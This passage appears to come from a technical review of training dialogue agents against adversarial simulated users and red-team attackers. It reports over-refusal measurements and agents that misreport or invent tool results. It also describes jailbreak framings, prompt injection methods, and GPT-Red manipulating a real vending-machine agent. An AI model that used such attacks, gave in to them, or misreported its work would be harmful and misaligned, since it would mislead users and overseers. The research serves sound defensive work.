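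Sharma and colleagues then collected five valid conversations for each of 50 tasks in each set. The table shows the average success rate and the estimated chance of succeeding four times out of four.

| Tasks | Agent | Average success, standard user | Average success, StressSim | Four out of four, standard user | Four out of four, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
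| τ-bench retail | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| τ-bench retail | Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.0% | 28.8% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| τ-bench airline | Kimi K2.6 | 40.8% | 34.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 92.4% | 78.4% | 82.0% | 38.4% |

The four-out-of-four figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because one failure in five conversations lowers a task's score from 100% to 20%, and a second lowers it to zero. Average success rates fell less, but still fell by 20 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28 for Kimi K2.6 in the retail tasks. All the agents ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

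In one failure, the agent lost track of what the user was asking for. The user had booked a restaurant table for six on Sunday, then asked for a time after 16:45 on Monday without saying that this was for a train, the next part of the task. The agent replaced the Sunday table with one on Monday. A person could have misread that message too, but a careful one would have asked before changing a confirmed booking. About half of the MultiWOZ planner instructions made the user refer indirectly to earlier details, and a similar share made the user hold back information until a later stage.

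Another failure was a wrong tool call, in which the agent gave the shop's software an incorrect instruction. A customer with a broken office chair chose and confirmed a different model as the replacement. The agent reported that the exchange was complete, but it had told the software to exchange the chair for another of the same model. Nothing in the conversation shows the error, so a judge that reads only the text would score it as a success. User models that look for tool errors need a judge with access to the records.

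StressSim also provides evidence about the league roles, because Sharma and colleagues tried instructions found against one agent on another.

| Agent tested on retail tasks | Source of the user's instructions | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard user | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Search against GPT-5.4 nano | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Search against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% |
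| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard user | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search against GPT-5.4 nano | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search against GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.2% |

The instructions found against smaller models had little or no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a new search against it worked well. This favours user models aimed at the current agent and suggests that a frozen user model can become less effective even if the agent is no more robust. GPT-5.6 Sol coped with StressSim's three-part user when the search had not targeted it, which answers a possible objection to the main comparison, that the standard user lacks those three parts.

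However, these models came from different companies or differed in size, while a league would contain successive versions of one agent, whose flaws may carry over more often from one to the next. A league exploiter would also search for instructions that work against several agents at once, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

### Vague, impatient and digressing users

Developers can also write difficult users by hand. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) defined four kinds in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drawing on marketing research and real chat logs. The first asks for services the agent cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking software has no seat selection. The second wanders off the subject and complains if the agent ignores this, the third loses its temper over delays, and the fourth sends messages that are too short or break off halfway. A program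 checked that the user eventually supplied everything the agent needed, and the team reran any conversation that failed.

The table gives success rates on 89 MultiWOZ booking tasks.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
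| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

Each kind of user caused different errors. When users requested unavailable services, some agents repeatedly looked up the same documentation, while Qwen3-235B more often made up results for tool calls it had never made. Digressions left bookings unfinished. Agents apologised to impatient users so often that they could run out of their 30 permitted steps, so some of these failures depend on that limit. Combining behaviours reduced success more than their separate effects suggest. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell by only three to five points when users either digressed or sent incomplete messages, but it dropped to 76.1% when one user did both.

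These agents are now old, but Sharma and colleagues tried versions of the same users on Gemini 3.8 Flash in the retail tasks. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts ranged from 14.4% with fragmentary messages to 39.2% with emotional users, compared with 32.0% with the standard user. None of the hand-written users was as hard for it as StressSim's. A league could search for combinations and timings of behaviors that the hand-written users don't cover.

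Shim and colleagues also showed that training on conversations with difficult users improves an agent. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful conversations with cooperative users. It completed 91.6% of tasks for cooperative users but only 61.2% when the user asked for unavailable services. When the training data included all four kinds of difficult user in equal parts, these rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%. The test users behaved in the same four ways as the training users, so this does not show that the model could handle other kinds of difficult user.

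### Over-refusal

To find over-refusal, a user model needs a harmless purpose and a first message that makes that purpose look suspicious. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. They simulated 5,970 such conversations with 14 models and measured how much each model supplied of the harmless information the user needed. They also scored each conversation for harm by its worst reply, from 1 to 5, and counted 4 or more as harmful.

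| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | After the user clarifies | Without clarification | Harm, first reply | Harm after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 37.0% | 17.8% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

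In the conversations without clarification, the user complained, rephrased the request or made small talk. The models gave somewhat more help in these conversations too, but the increase was much smaller than when the user explained the purpose, so most of them did respond to reasons. The rise in harm varied widely. Part of it comes from taking the worst of several replies, and Qwen3-Next-80B reached 3.3 even without clarification.

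Zheng and colleagues fixed the sequence of the user's moves in advance. A trained user model could instead search for good explanations that the current agent wrongly rejects. The agent would also have to train with user models that have harmful goals, because it cannot check what a user says about a marketing course. If every user who offered an explanation during training were honest, the agent would learn to believe every explanation.

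### Unequal treatment

Unequal treatment shows up only when conversations with different users are compared, but judges usually score one conversation at a time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete τ-bench retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The dialect gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

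This evidence comes from real people, and simulated users may not reproduce it. The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for the other group. A league of ordinary simulated users could therefore miss the people the agent serves worst.

To reveal whether an agent serves some speakers worse than others, a user model would have to attempt the same task twice, with the same facts but a different dialect or background, and earn a reward for the difference in results. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) already compares different simulated users on the same task and checks whether each stays in character and keeps to the facts. That check would matter even more in training, because a user model could widen the difference by making one of its characters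 harder to understand than any real speaker.

### Changing the simulated user during training

Keeping the simulated user fixed makes it easier to compare agents. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same user model, with the same kinds of hidden adversarial goals, for every agent it tests. But an agent trained against a fixed user may learn that user's quirks, or improve until the user no longer exposes its weaknesses.

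In *EAU* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 5, adjust the simulated user. The agent reads the training logs, can intervene during a run, and can edit the simulated user, the rewards, the conversation limits and some training settings. In the runs they describe in detail, half of the conversations used an ordinary language model as the user, and the other half used a "symbolic" user, a set of explicit rules for what to reveal and when, which the coding agent can change precisely.

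The main test was ColBench, where the agent has to question a user about an incomplete request and then write a program. A Qwen3-4B agent trained with EAU fully succeeded in 60.0% of tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method, 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 20.7% for a coding agent without the symbolic user or EAU's instructions for stepping in. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%. EAU could use up to five training runs, and Cai and colleagues did not match total computing power across methods.

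It is unclear how much of the ColBench gain came from adapting the user. In the two runs with detailed records, the coding agent let the symbolic user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, which gave away the reference solution. It also made the user volunteer information more often, after which the dialogue agent succeeded more often but asked fewer questions. The coding agent reversed both changes. Mixing the two kinds of user without any adaptation raised success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, well within the variation between evaluations. One of the clearest repairs was to a faulty counter that had stalled 41% of conversations.

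EAU's simulated user was not an adversary in the league's sense, because it received no reward when the dialogue agent failed. The coding agent could make training harder only after the dialogue agent's recent success rate had reached 80%.

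## Training the agent and its user models against each other

A league for a dialogue agent would repeat these steps many thousands of times:

1. Choose an opponent. When the agent is training, a program picks a user model for it, either a current one or a frozen copy, using PFSP or a similar rule. When a user model is training, the program picks a version of the agent.
2. Hold the conversation. The user model receives a goal, such as getting a refund that the airline's rules forbid, and the two models write alternate turns until the conversation ends or reaches a limit.
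3. Judge the result. The judge checks that the attempt was valid, then decides whether the agent failed.
4. Update the models. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent, the user model or both.
5. Save copies. At intervals, the program adds frozen copies of the models to the league.
6. Refresh the payoff matrix. The new copies talk to the saved opponents, and the results update the win rates that step 1 relies on.

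The last step requires many conversations. If the league holds 20 versions of the agent and 20 user models, adding one more of each creates 41 new pairs. Estimating a failure rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 conversations, so estimating the rate for every new pair would take nearly 20,000. PFSP requires only the current agent's results against the 21 user models, which take about half as many conversations.

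### How fixing one failure can bring back another

In this invented example, developers train an airline's agent in rounds, each time against only the newest user model. The first user model, U1, gets forbidden refunds by claiming to work for the airline. Training against U1 produces agent A1. The developers then train U2 against A1, and U2 learns to use emotional appeals. Training against U2 produces A2. U3 beats A2 by refusing to drop its request, and training against U3 produces A3. The table shows the share of conversations that each agent handles correctly.

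| | U1 (claims authority) | U2 (appeals to emotion) | U3 (persists) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 95% | 40% | 70% | 68% |
| A2 | 60% | 95% | 35% | 63% |
| A3 | 30% | 75% | 95% | 67% |

Developers who tested each agent only against the user model it had just trained with would see 95% every time, even though the average has hardly moved and A3 gives in to most claims of authority. A fourth user model would probably rediscover this weakness, and the cycle would start again. Because U1 never appears when the agent trains against U3 alone, that training rewards any change that helps against U3, even one that worsens the agent's record against U1.

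Now suppose that the developers keep U1 and U2 as frozen opponents and choose among all three with f_hard and p = 2. When A2 starts training, it fails in 40% of conversations with U1, 5% with U2 and 65% with U3. Each user model's share of the training conversations is proportional to the square of the agent's failure rate with it, so U1 gets 27%, U2 less than 1% and U3 72%. If the agent then started failing more often with U1, U1's share would grow, reaching 88% at A3's failure rates. Training would therefore keep pushing the agent away from A3 and towards a policy that copes with all three user models, perhaps succeeding in 90% of conversations with each.

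This depends on refreshing the matrix. If the program kept using A2's old results, U1 would stay at 27% however badly the agent did against it. Replay protects the agent only against user models already in the league. After nine rounds of training, KataGo still beat its old adversaries but lost to new ones.

Another remedy is to keep the old agents as well and pick one at random for each conversation. In the example, using A1 for 42% of conversations, A2 for 30% and A3 for 28% gives a success rate of 66% against every user model, whereas each agent alone drops to 40% or lower against one of them. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture for mazes, navigation and simulated driving, with a language model writing both the policies and the environments as computer code. It is a form of PSRO. In each round, the system writes several candidate policies, keeps the one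 that does best in the newest environment and recalculates the mixture. It then writes several candidate environments and keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

Sygkounas and colleagues found that the mixture was essential for preventing forgetting, but it suits dialogue less well. In the airline example, 66% is far below what one well-trained agent might achieve, and a user who claimed authority could keep opening new conversations until A3 answered.

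### Measuring forgetting in a real training run

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, give forgetting a definition that developers can measure. Take all the attacks that worked on the agent at an earlier time t₀. If ASR_t(x) is the probability that attack x succeeds against the agent at time t, forgetting is

F(t₀, t) = the average over x of [ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)].

A positive F means that old attacks work better now than when they were new. F can miss forgetting because it ignores any improvement in between. Suppose the airline's original agent had failed in 80% of conversations with U1. A1 fails in 5% and A3 in 70%, so F for A3 would be −10 percentage points and would show no forgetting. Comparing each agent's failure rate with the lowest earlier rate for the same user model would catch the relapse.

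In DACE, an attacker rewrites a request and the dialogue agent replies once. The attacker trains for one step while the agent is frozen, then they switch roles. The agent trains on new attacks mixed with old ones from an archive. The archive stores the text of attacks rather than copies of the attacker, which is enough only because each attack is a single message.

For each archived attack, DACE counts s successes and f failures and estimates the chance of success as

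(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

Before each round it multiplies both counts by 0.9, so older evidence counts for less as the agent changes. It then draws a random value for each attack from the range of probabilities that the counts support, and replays the attacks with the highest values. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours attacks known to work but sometimes retries uncertain ones.

DACE deletes an attack when its estimated success rate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the agent resists it once in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to 0.49 and then 0.38, and DACE removes the attack from the archive. DACE then can't use that attack to detect whether the agent has become vulnerable to it again. A league keeps frozen opponents even when they stop winning, and PFSP returns to them if they start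 winning again.

Yu and colleagues tested agents against attackers from different rounds. No agent failed on more than 1.88% of attacks by attackers from earlier rounds, so this run shows no sign of the airline agent's cycle. Replay may not be the only reason, because DACE also rewarded its attacker for using many kinds of attack.

Their results also show how a payoff matrix can mislead, since a low attack success rate can reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust defender. In *MAGIC*, the earlier attacker-defender system, the final attacker succeeded on only 3.8% of 600 harmful requests against its own defender, while DACE's attacker succeeded on 16.3% against the same defender. MAGIC's attacker had become worse during training. Against four models it had never faced, its success rate averaged 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker and 67.7% for DACE's. When a user model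 stops winning, developers should therefore test it on other agents before concluding that their own has improved.

DACE trained only on single messages, and much of the protection disappeared in longer conversations. After training, at least one of ten multi-turn strategies still worked against its 7-billion-parameter agent for 79.1% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before.

### Taking turns or updating both sides at once

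AlphaStar updated all twelve of its agents at once, but they played many of their games against frozen copies. Most of the dialogue systems freeze one side while the other trains. One side may train for a single step before they switch, as in DACE, or for long enough to train a new model.

Updating the agent and the user model simultaneously can drive both away from equilibrium, as a simple game shows. The agent picks a number x and scores xy, while the user model picks a number y and scores −xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both sides update at once, each moving in the direction that improves its own score with step size η, the new values are x + ηy and y − ηx. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. With η = 0.5 and a start at x = 1 and y = 0, the two are more than nine times as far from equilibrium after 20 rounds. If the user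 model instead waits for the agent's move and responds to the new x, the distance never exceeds 1.16, but it never shrinks to zero because the two sides keep circling the equilibrium.

Training the two sides in turn therefore gives each a steady target but does not prevent cycles. Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) say in *RL-ADA* that their method avoids cycling because it freezes one side while training the other. But the airline's developers also trained the two sides in turn and still got cycles, which training against saved opponents would have helped prevent.

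Freezing one side throughout training works worse than letting both sides adapt. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers that hide flaws in computer code and reviewers that look for them. On unfamiliar applications, where guessing would score 50%, reviewers trained against adapting attackers scored 64.8%. Reviewers trained against a frozen attacker scored 60.8%, little better than the 59.3% of a model trained only on labelled examples. This comparison does not show whether training the two sides in short turns works better than updating them simultaneously.

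### Populations on both sides

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at something like a league for dialogue. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, they applied PSRO to a population of attackers and a population of dialogue agents. All the models had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards. Each population started with one model, and every iteration added a new attacker and then a new agent.

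Each conversation lasted three rounds. The first attack came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. A toxicity model scored each reply, with a positive score meaning harmful. The attacker's reward was this score plus a bonus for variety, and the agent's reward was the negative of the attacker's.

Ma and colleagues tracked exploitability, the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. Best responses here have to be found by training, so a better-trained opponent might have gained more.

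The share of replies with a positive toxicity score fell from 52% to 1% for the human-written first messages, and to roughly 10% in later rounds of conversation. The attackers also improved, with the last one succeeding about 70% of the time against the original agent, compared with 40% for the first. When many attacks succeeded in one round of conversation, even more tended to succeed in the next, and when few did, the rate tended to keep falling, which a test of only one exchange would miss.

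The strongest argument for populations comes from tests against opponents that the models had not trained with. An agent trained against a single fixed attacker had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against one from the population. Likewise, an attacker trained against a single fixed agent scored +10.02 against that agent but −6.90 against one from the population. However, the same toxicity model supplied the training reward and measured these results, so both populations may have learned to exploit its errors.

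The spread of payoffs widened and then narrowed during training. Ma and colleagues took this as confirmation that the game has the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and colleagues described. This is weak evidence, because the spread would also narrow if the agents came to win nearly every conversation, which they did by the end of training.

In a newer comparison, Pahwa and colleagues also used their method to train guards, models that screen requests to another model. Four attackers and four guards took turns training, each side against all four frozen opponents. Every 50 rounds, the system replaced the weakest model with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two.

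| Guard | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained in a single attacker-guard pair | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Trained in populations of four | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Populations, with each model scored against others facing the same task | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Attack success is the rate over 1,725 test items, measured by a different judge from the one used in training. All three trained guards had the same training budget, and each result for the populations comes from a single guard, as it would in a released product. The population therefore helped as a training method, even though users would never interact with most of it. But a guard has an easier task than a dialogue agent because it only has to classify messages, not write helpful replies.

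### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model instead of a population. The model writes attacks and answers them without seeing the private reasoning behind them, and training updates the same weights for both roles at the same time. Because the two roles have largely opposite rewards, the system compares each attempt only with others in the same role. Liu and colleagues found this critical for one model to learn both roles.

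Self-RedTeam's theorem, that the reward model rates every reply as safe at a Nash equilibrium, assumes an attacker that can find every prompt that would elicit an unsafe reply. A trained attacker covers only the attacks it has discovered, and a KL penalty keeps it near its starting model. The definition of a Nash equilibrium also assumes that each player can change strategy alone, but in Self-RedTeam an update to the attacker changes the defender too.

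The theorem also assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. But in the team's training rewards, refusing a harmful request earns points for safety and for a correct refusal, while refusing a harmless one earns points for safety and loses points for the refusal. The attacker earns extra points for keeping the request's original intent, so the game is not quite zero-sum. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for self-play.

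Their experiments are better evidence. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and compares self-play with training only the defender against a fixed set of attacks. Attack success is the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that drew a harmful reply. Conversation quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered | Conversation quality |
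|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus practice on the model's original answers | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus practice on the model's original answers | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Training against an adapting attacker made the model safer in both comparisons. Without the extra practice, the model became much worse at ordinary conversation, but adding the practice lost part of the safety gain. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks because the model had to write new attacks during training.

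The benefit was again smaller in longer conversations. An automated multi-turn attacker succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% against the self-play version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam also uses vanilla self-play, in which the attacker is always the current model, so it has no safeguard against forgetting earlier attacks.

### A bank's agent and its difficult customer

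RL-ADA is closer to ordinary customer service. Narayanan and colleagues at the company Centific trained a bank's support agent with 3 billion parameters against a customer model with 7 billion. The customer has one of 78 hidden reasons for calling, and the agent has to choose the right one of six tools, such as disputing a charge or passing the call to a person. The agent earns rewards for checking the customer's identity, choosing the right tool and ending the call properly. The customer earns rewards when the agent picks the wrong tool and when its own messages sound like a real caller's. It loses points for stating its reason for calling outright.

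Each match consists of 180 conversations, 18 in each of ten scenarios. Afterwards the weaker side trains for 80 steps while the other stays frozen, using transcripts of which 70% are failures and 30% successes. The successes are there to prevent forgetting. In practice the two sides simply alternated. The results fill in part of a payoff matrix, which shows the agent's win rate:

| | Original customer | Customer retrained once | Customer retrained twice |
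|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 59% | – | – |
| Agent retrained once | 68% | 56% | – |
| Agent retrained twice | – | 64% | 62% |

The agent's win rate rose whenever the agent had just trained and fell whenever the customer had. Real competition would produce this pattern, but the figures vary by about eight points between runs, so most of the differences could be noise. The bottom-left cell is empty because nobody played the final agent against the original customer, which is the match that would reveal forgetting.

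Training stopped because the agent had won at least 60% of conversations in two consecutive matches and its win rate had changed by no more than five percentage points. The win rates were so noisy that a change this small is weak evidence that performance had levelled off. Even if the win rate against one customer is steady, a new customer could still find weaknesses.

On 12 separate test scenarios, the agent chose the right tool in 100%, up from 75% before training. It handled 50% correctly in every respect, up from 25%, a gain of three scenarios. Outright failures stayed at 33%, although their cause changed from wrong tools to poor procedure and conversation. The test scenarios were evidently easier than the trained customer, against which the same agent still lost 38% of conversations. In one of those, the customer mentioned a possible double payment but seemed unsure, and the agent passed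 the call to a person instead of opening a dispute.

The simulated customer's main new tactic was to bury its request in realistic detail about shops, amounts and events. Real callers do this too, so such failures are worth finding. The simulated customer also sometimes acted as the bank's employee. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this with firmer instructions but did not eliminate it.

### GPT-Red

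In the largest published training run of this kind, OpenAI trained one attacker against many defenders to make the attacker more versatile (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The proposed league would do the reverse, training one dialogue agent against many user models to make the agent more robust.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that conflict with those of the developer or user. The planted instructions can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in something the defender reads while working, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). GPT-Red therefore often plays the author of a document rather than a user. It also trained on some conversations in which it tried to get forbidden help.

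Each iteration of training has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task and a defender.
2. It selects a place for the attack, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
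5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step lets the attacker learn about the particular defender it faces. In a test with an attacker that was not learning, revising one attack over several tries worked better than the same number of independent attempts. Most user models in other studies get one conversation and no practice beforehand, so they poorly imitate people who come back and try again.

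Wallace and colleagues first ran smaller experiments in which they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model with a prompt, the same model allowed to test its drafts, and an attacker trained alongside the defender. The third produced the fastest gains and the most robust final defender. This attacker's success rate fell as the defender learned to resist one type of attack and rose as the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker showed little sign of forgetting.

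Training the attacker alone gave worse results. The attacker did well mainly against the defender it had practised on, and it was more likely to fall back on a few strategies. Self-play with just one defender often narrowed the attacker's strategies in the same way. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. In one run, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, which shows that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender. This also suggests that a user model trained against one company's agent may reveal little about another's.

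For the full run, the team started from GPT-5.5 and included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 among the defenders. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 more often than human participants had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

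### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, as it had used attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. This amounts to a slow loop across releases, in which attackers train against past models and their attacks help train a new one.

The team held back several kinds of test from GPT-5.6's training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6's success rate at resisting these attacks rose above 50% in every held-out group and reached 89% in the best. Other results were higher:

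| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition's scenarios | Average attack success below 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | All resisted, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red. The smaller experiments with three kinds of attacker are better evidence that self-play itself helps. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the serious failures appeared when researchers trained a new adversary against the improved program.

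For a league of users, the main limitation, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that span several turns, on images and on obtaining forbidden content. Its results are strongest for instructions hidden in a single document or message, and provide much less evidence about a user who wears an agent down over twenty turns.

### Which parts of a league each system has

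The table compares the systems by the parts they share with AlphaStar's league. "In turns" means one side stays frozen while the other trains.

| System | Adversaries in training | Agents in training | Past opponents | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A growing population | A growing population | Saved models, chosen through the payoff matrix | In turns |
| Self-RedTeam | One, with the agent's own weights | One | None | Both at once |
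| MASP | One | One | None | In turns |
| RL-ADA | One | One | Transcripts of recent matches | In turns |
| DACE | One | One | Saved attacks, chosen by estimated success | In turns |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four | Four guards | None | In turns |
| GPT-Red | One | Many | Earlier OpenAI models among the defenders | Both at once |

None of the seven has all the parts. Ma and colleagues' system comes closest, but it has no resets and no separate main and league exploiters, and it produces a mixture of agents instead of a single main agent. Only MASP and RL-ADA have an adversary that behaves like an ordinary customer or donor throughout a conversation. Liu and colleagues trained MASP's user model against the newly updated agent in each round, and RL-ADA does much the same, so in both systems the agent trains only against the latest version of one user.

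## Keeping the user models diverse

A league makes its agent more robust only if its user models find different weaknesses, and reinforcement learning makes this harder. A user model may start with a wide range of approaches, but training tends to leave it with only the few that succeed most often, a problem called diversity collapse. Every copy the league saves after that uses the same few approaches.

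### How a reward for success narrows behaviour

Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. One round of training works as follows:

1. The user model writes a group of attempts at one goal, such as getting a forbidden refund.
2. The agent replies to each attempt, and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
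3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive for successes and negative for failures.
4. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.
5. The updated user model writes the next group, which contains more attempts like the earlier successes.

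In this invented example, ten of a group's 16 attempts claim authority, and three of them succeed. The other six appeal to emotion, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages sum to +1.15 for the claims of authority and −1.15 for the emotional appeals. The update therefore discourages emotional appeals overall, although they sometimes work and the agent still needs to learn to handle them.

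The effect compounds each round. Suppose the two approaches start out equally common and succeed 30% and 20% of the time, and each new batch copies the mix of approaches among the last batch's successes. The ratio of the better approach to the worse one then grows by 50% each round, so the better approach makes up 88% of attempts after five rounds and 98% after ten.

A KL penalty limits this only if it is strong. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy uses each approach in proportion to π₀ × exp(s/β), where π₀ is the approach's starting probability and s is its success rate. In the example, the better approach would level off at 73% of attempts with β = 0.1, but at more than 99.9% with β = 0.01.

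### AdvGRPO and the limits of random wording

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found this narrowing in AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains an attacker and a defender in turn. The attackers came to rely on a narrow set of framings. Their reward depended on how harmful the defender's replies were and on whether the attacker's messages were coherent and faithful to the goal, but nothing in it favoured variety. The attackers still became very effective, and the best one got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench's requests within five turns.

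This may have weakened the defender. Training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's prompts against it from 85.9% to 21.2%, but the success rate of the DAN prompts, which were less like the attacker's, fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that more varied attacks would have helped, though they did not test this.

They did test two methods that act on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An entropy bonus rewarded the attacker for higher entropy in the first five tokens of a message, which usually determine its framing. On-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO) strengthens some token updates and weakens others so that their effects on entropy cancel out. The table compares three attackers after 200 steps of training against a fixed GPT-4.1. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning,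 and the distance between two embeddings is small when the texts have similar meanings.

| | Neither method | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks a little more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points, and a slightly larger bonus made them incoherent. OPEFO made very little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that without the bonus, the attacker nearly always presented its request as research for a novel. With the bonus, it also mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

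Entropy is a poor target for diversity because it measures uncertainty about words. An attacker can assign similar probabilities to many cities as the setting of its novel and still write about a novel every time.

### Measuring the loss of diversity

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a simpler reward of 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. In each of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained for 24 updates, and a much smaller defender trained once after every two attacker updates. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 single-message attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.

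Tava's measure is attack diversity retention (ADR), the spread of the attacker's attempts relative to the spread before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

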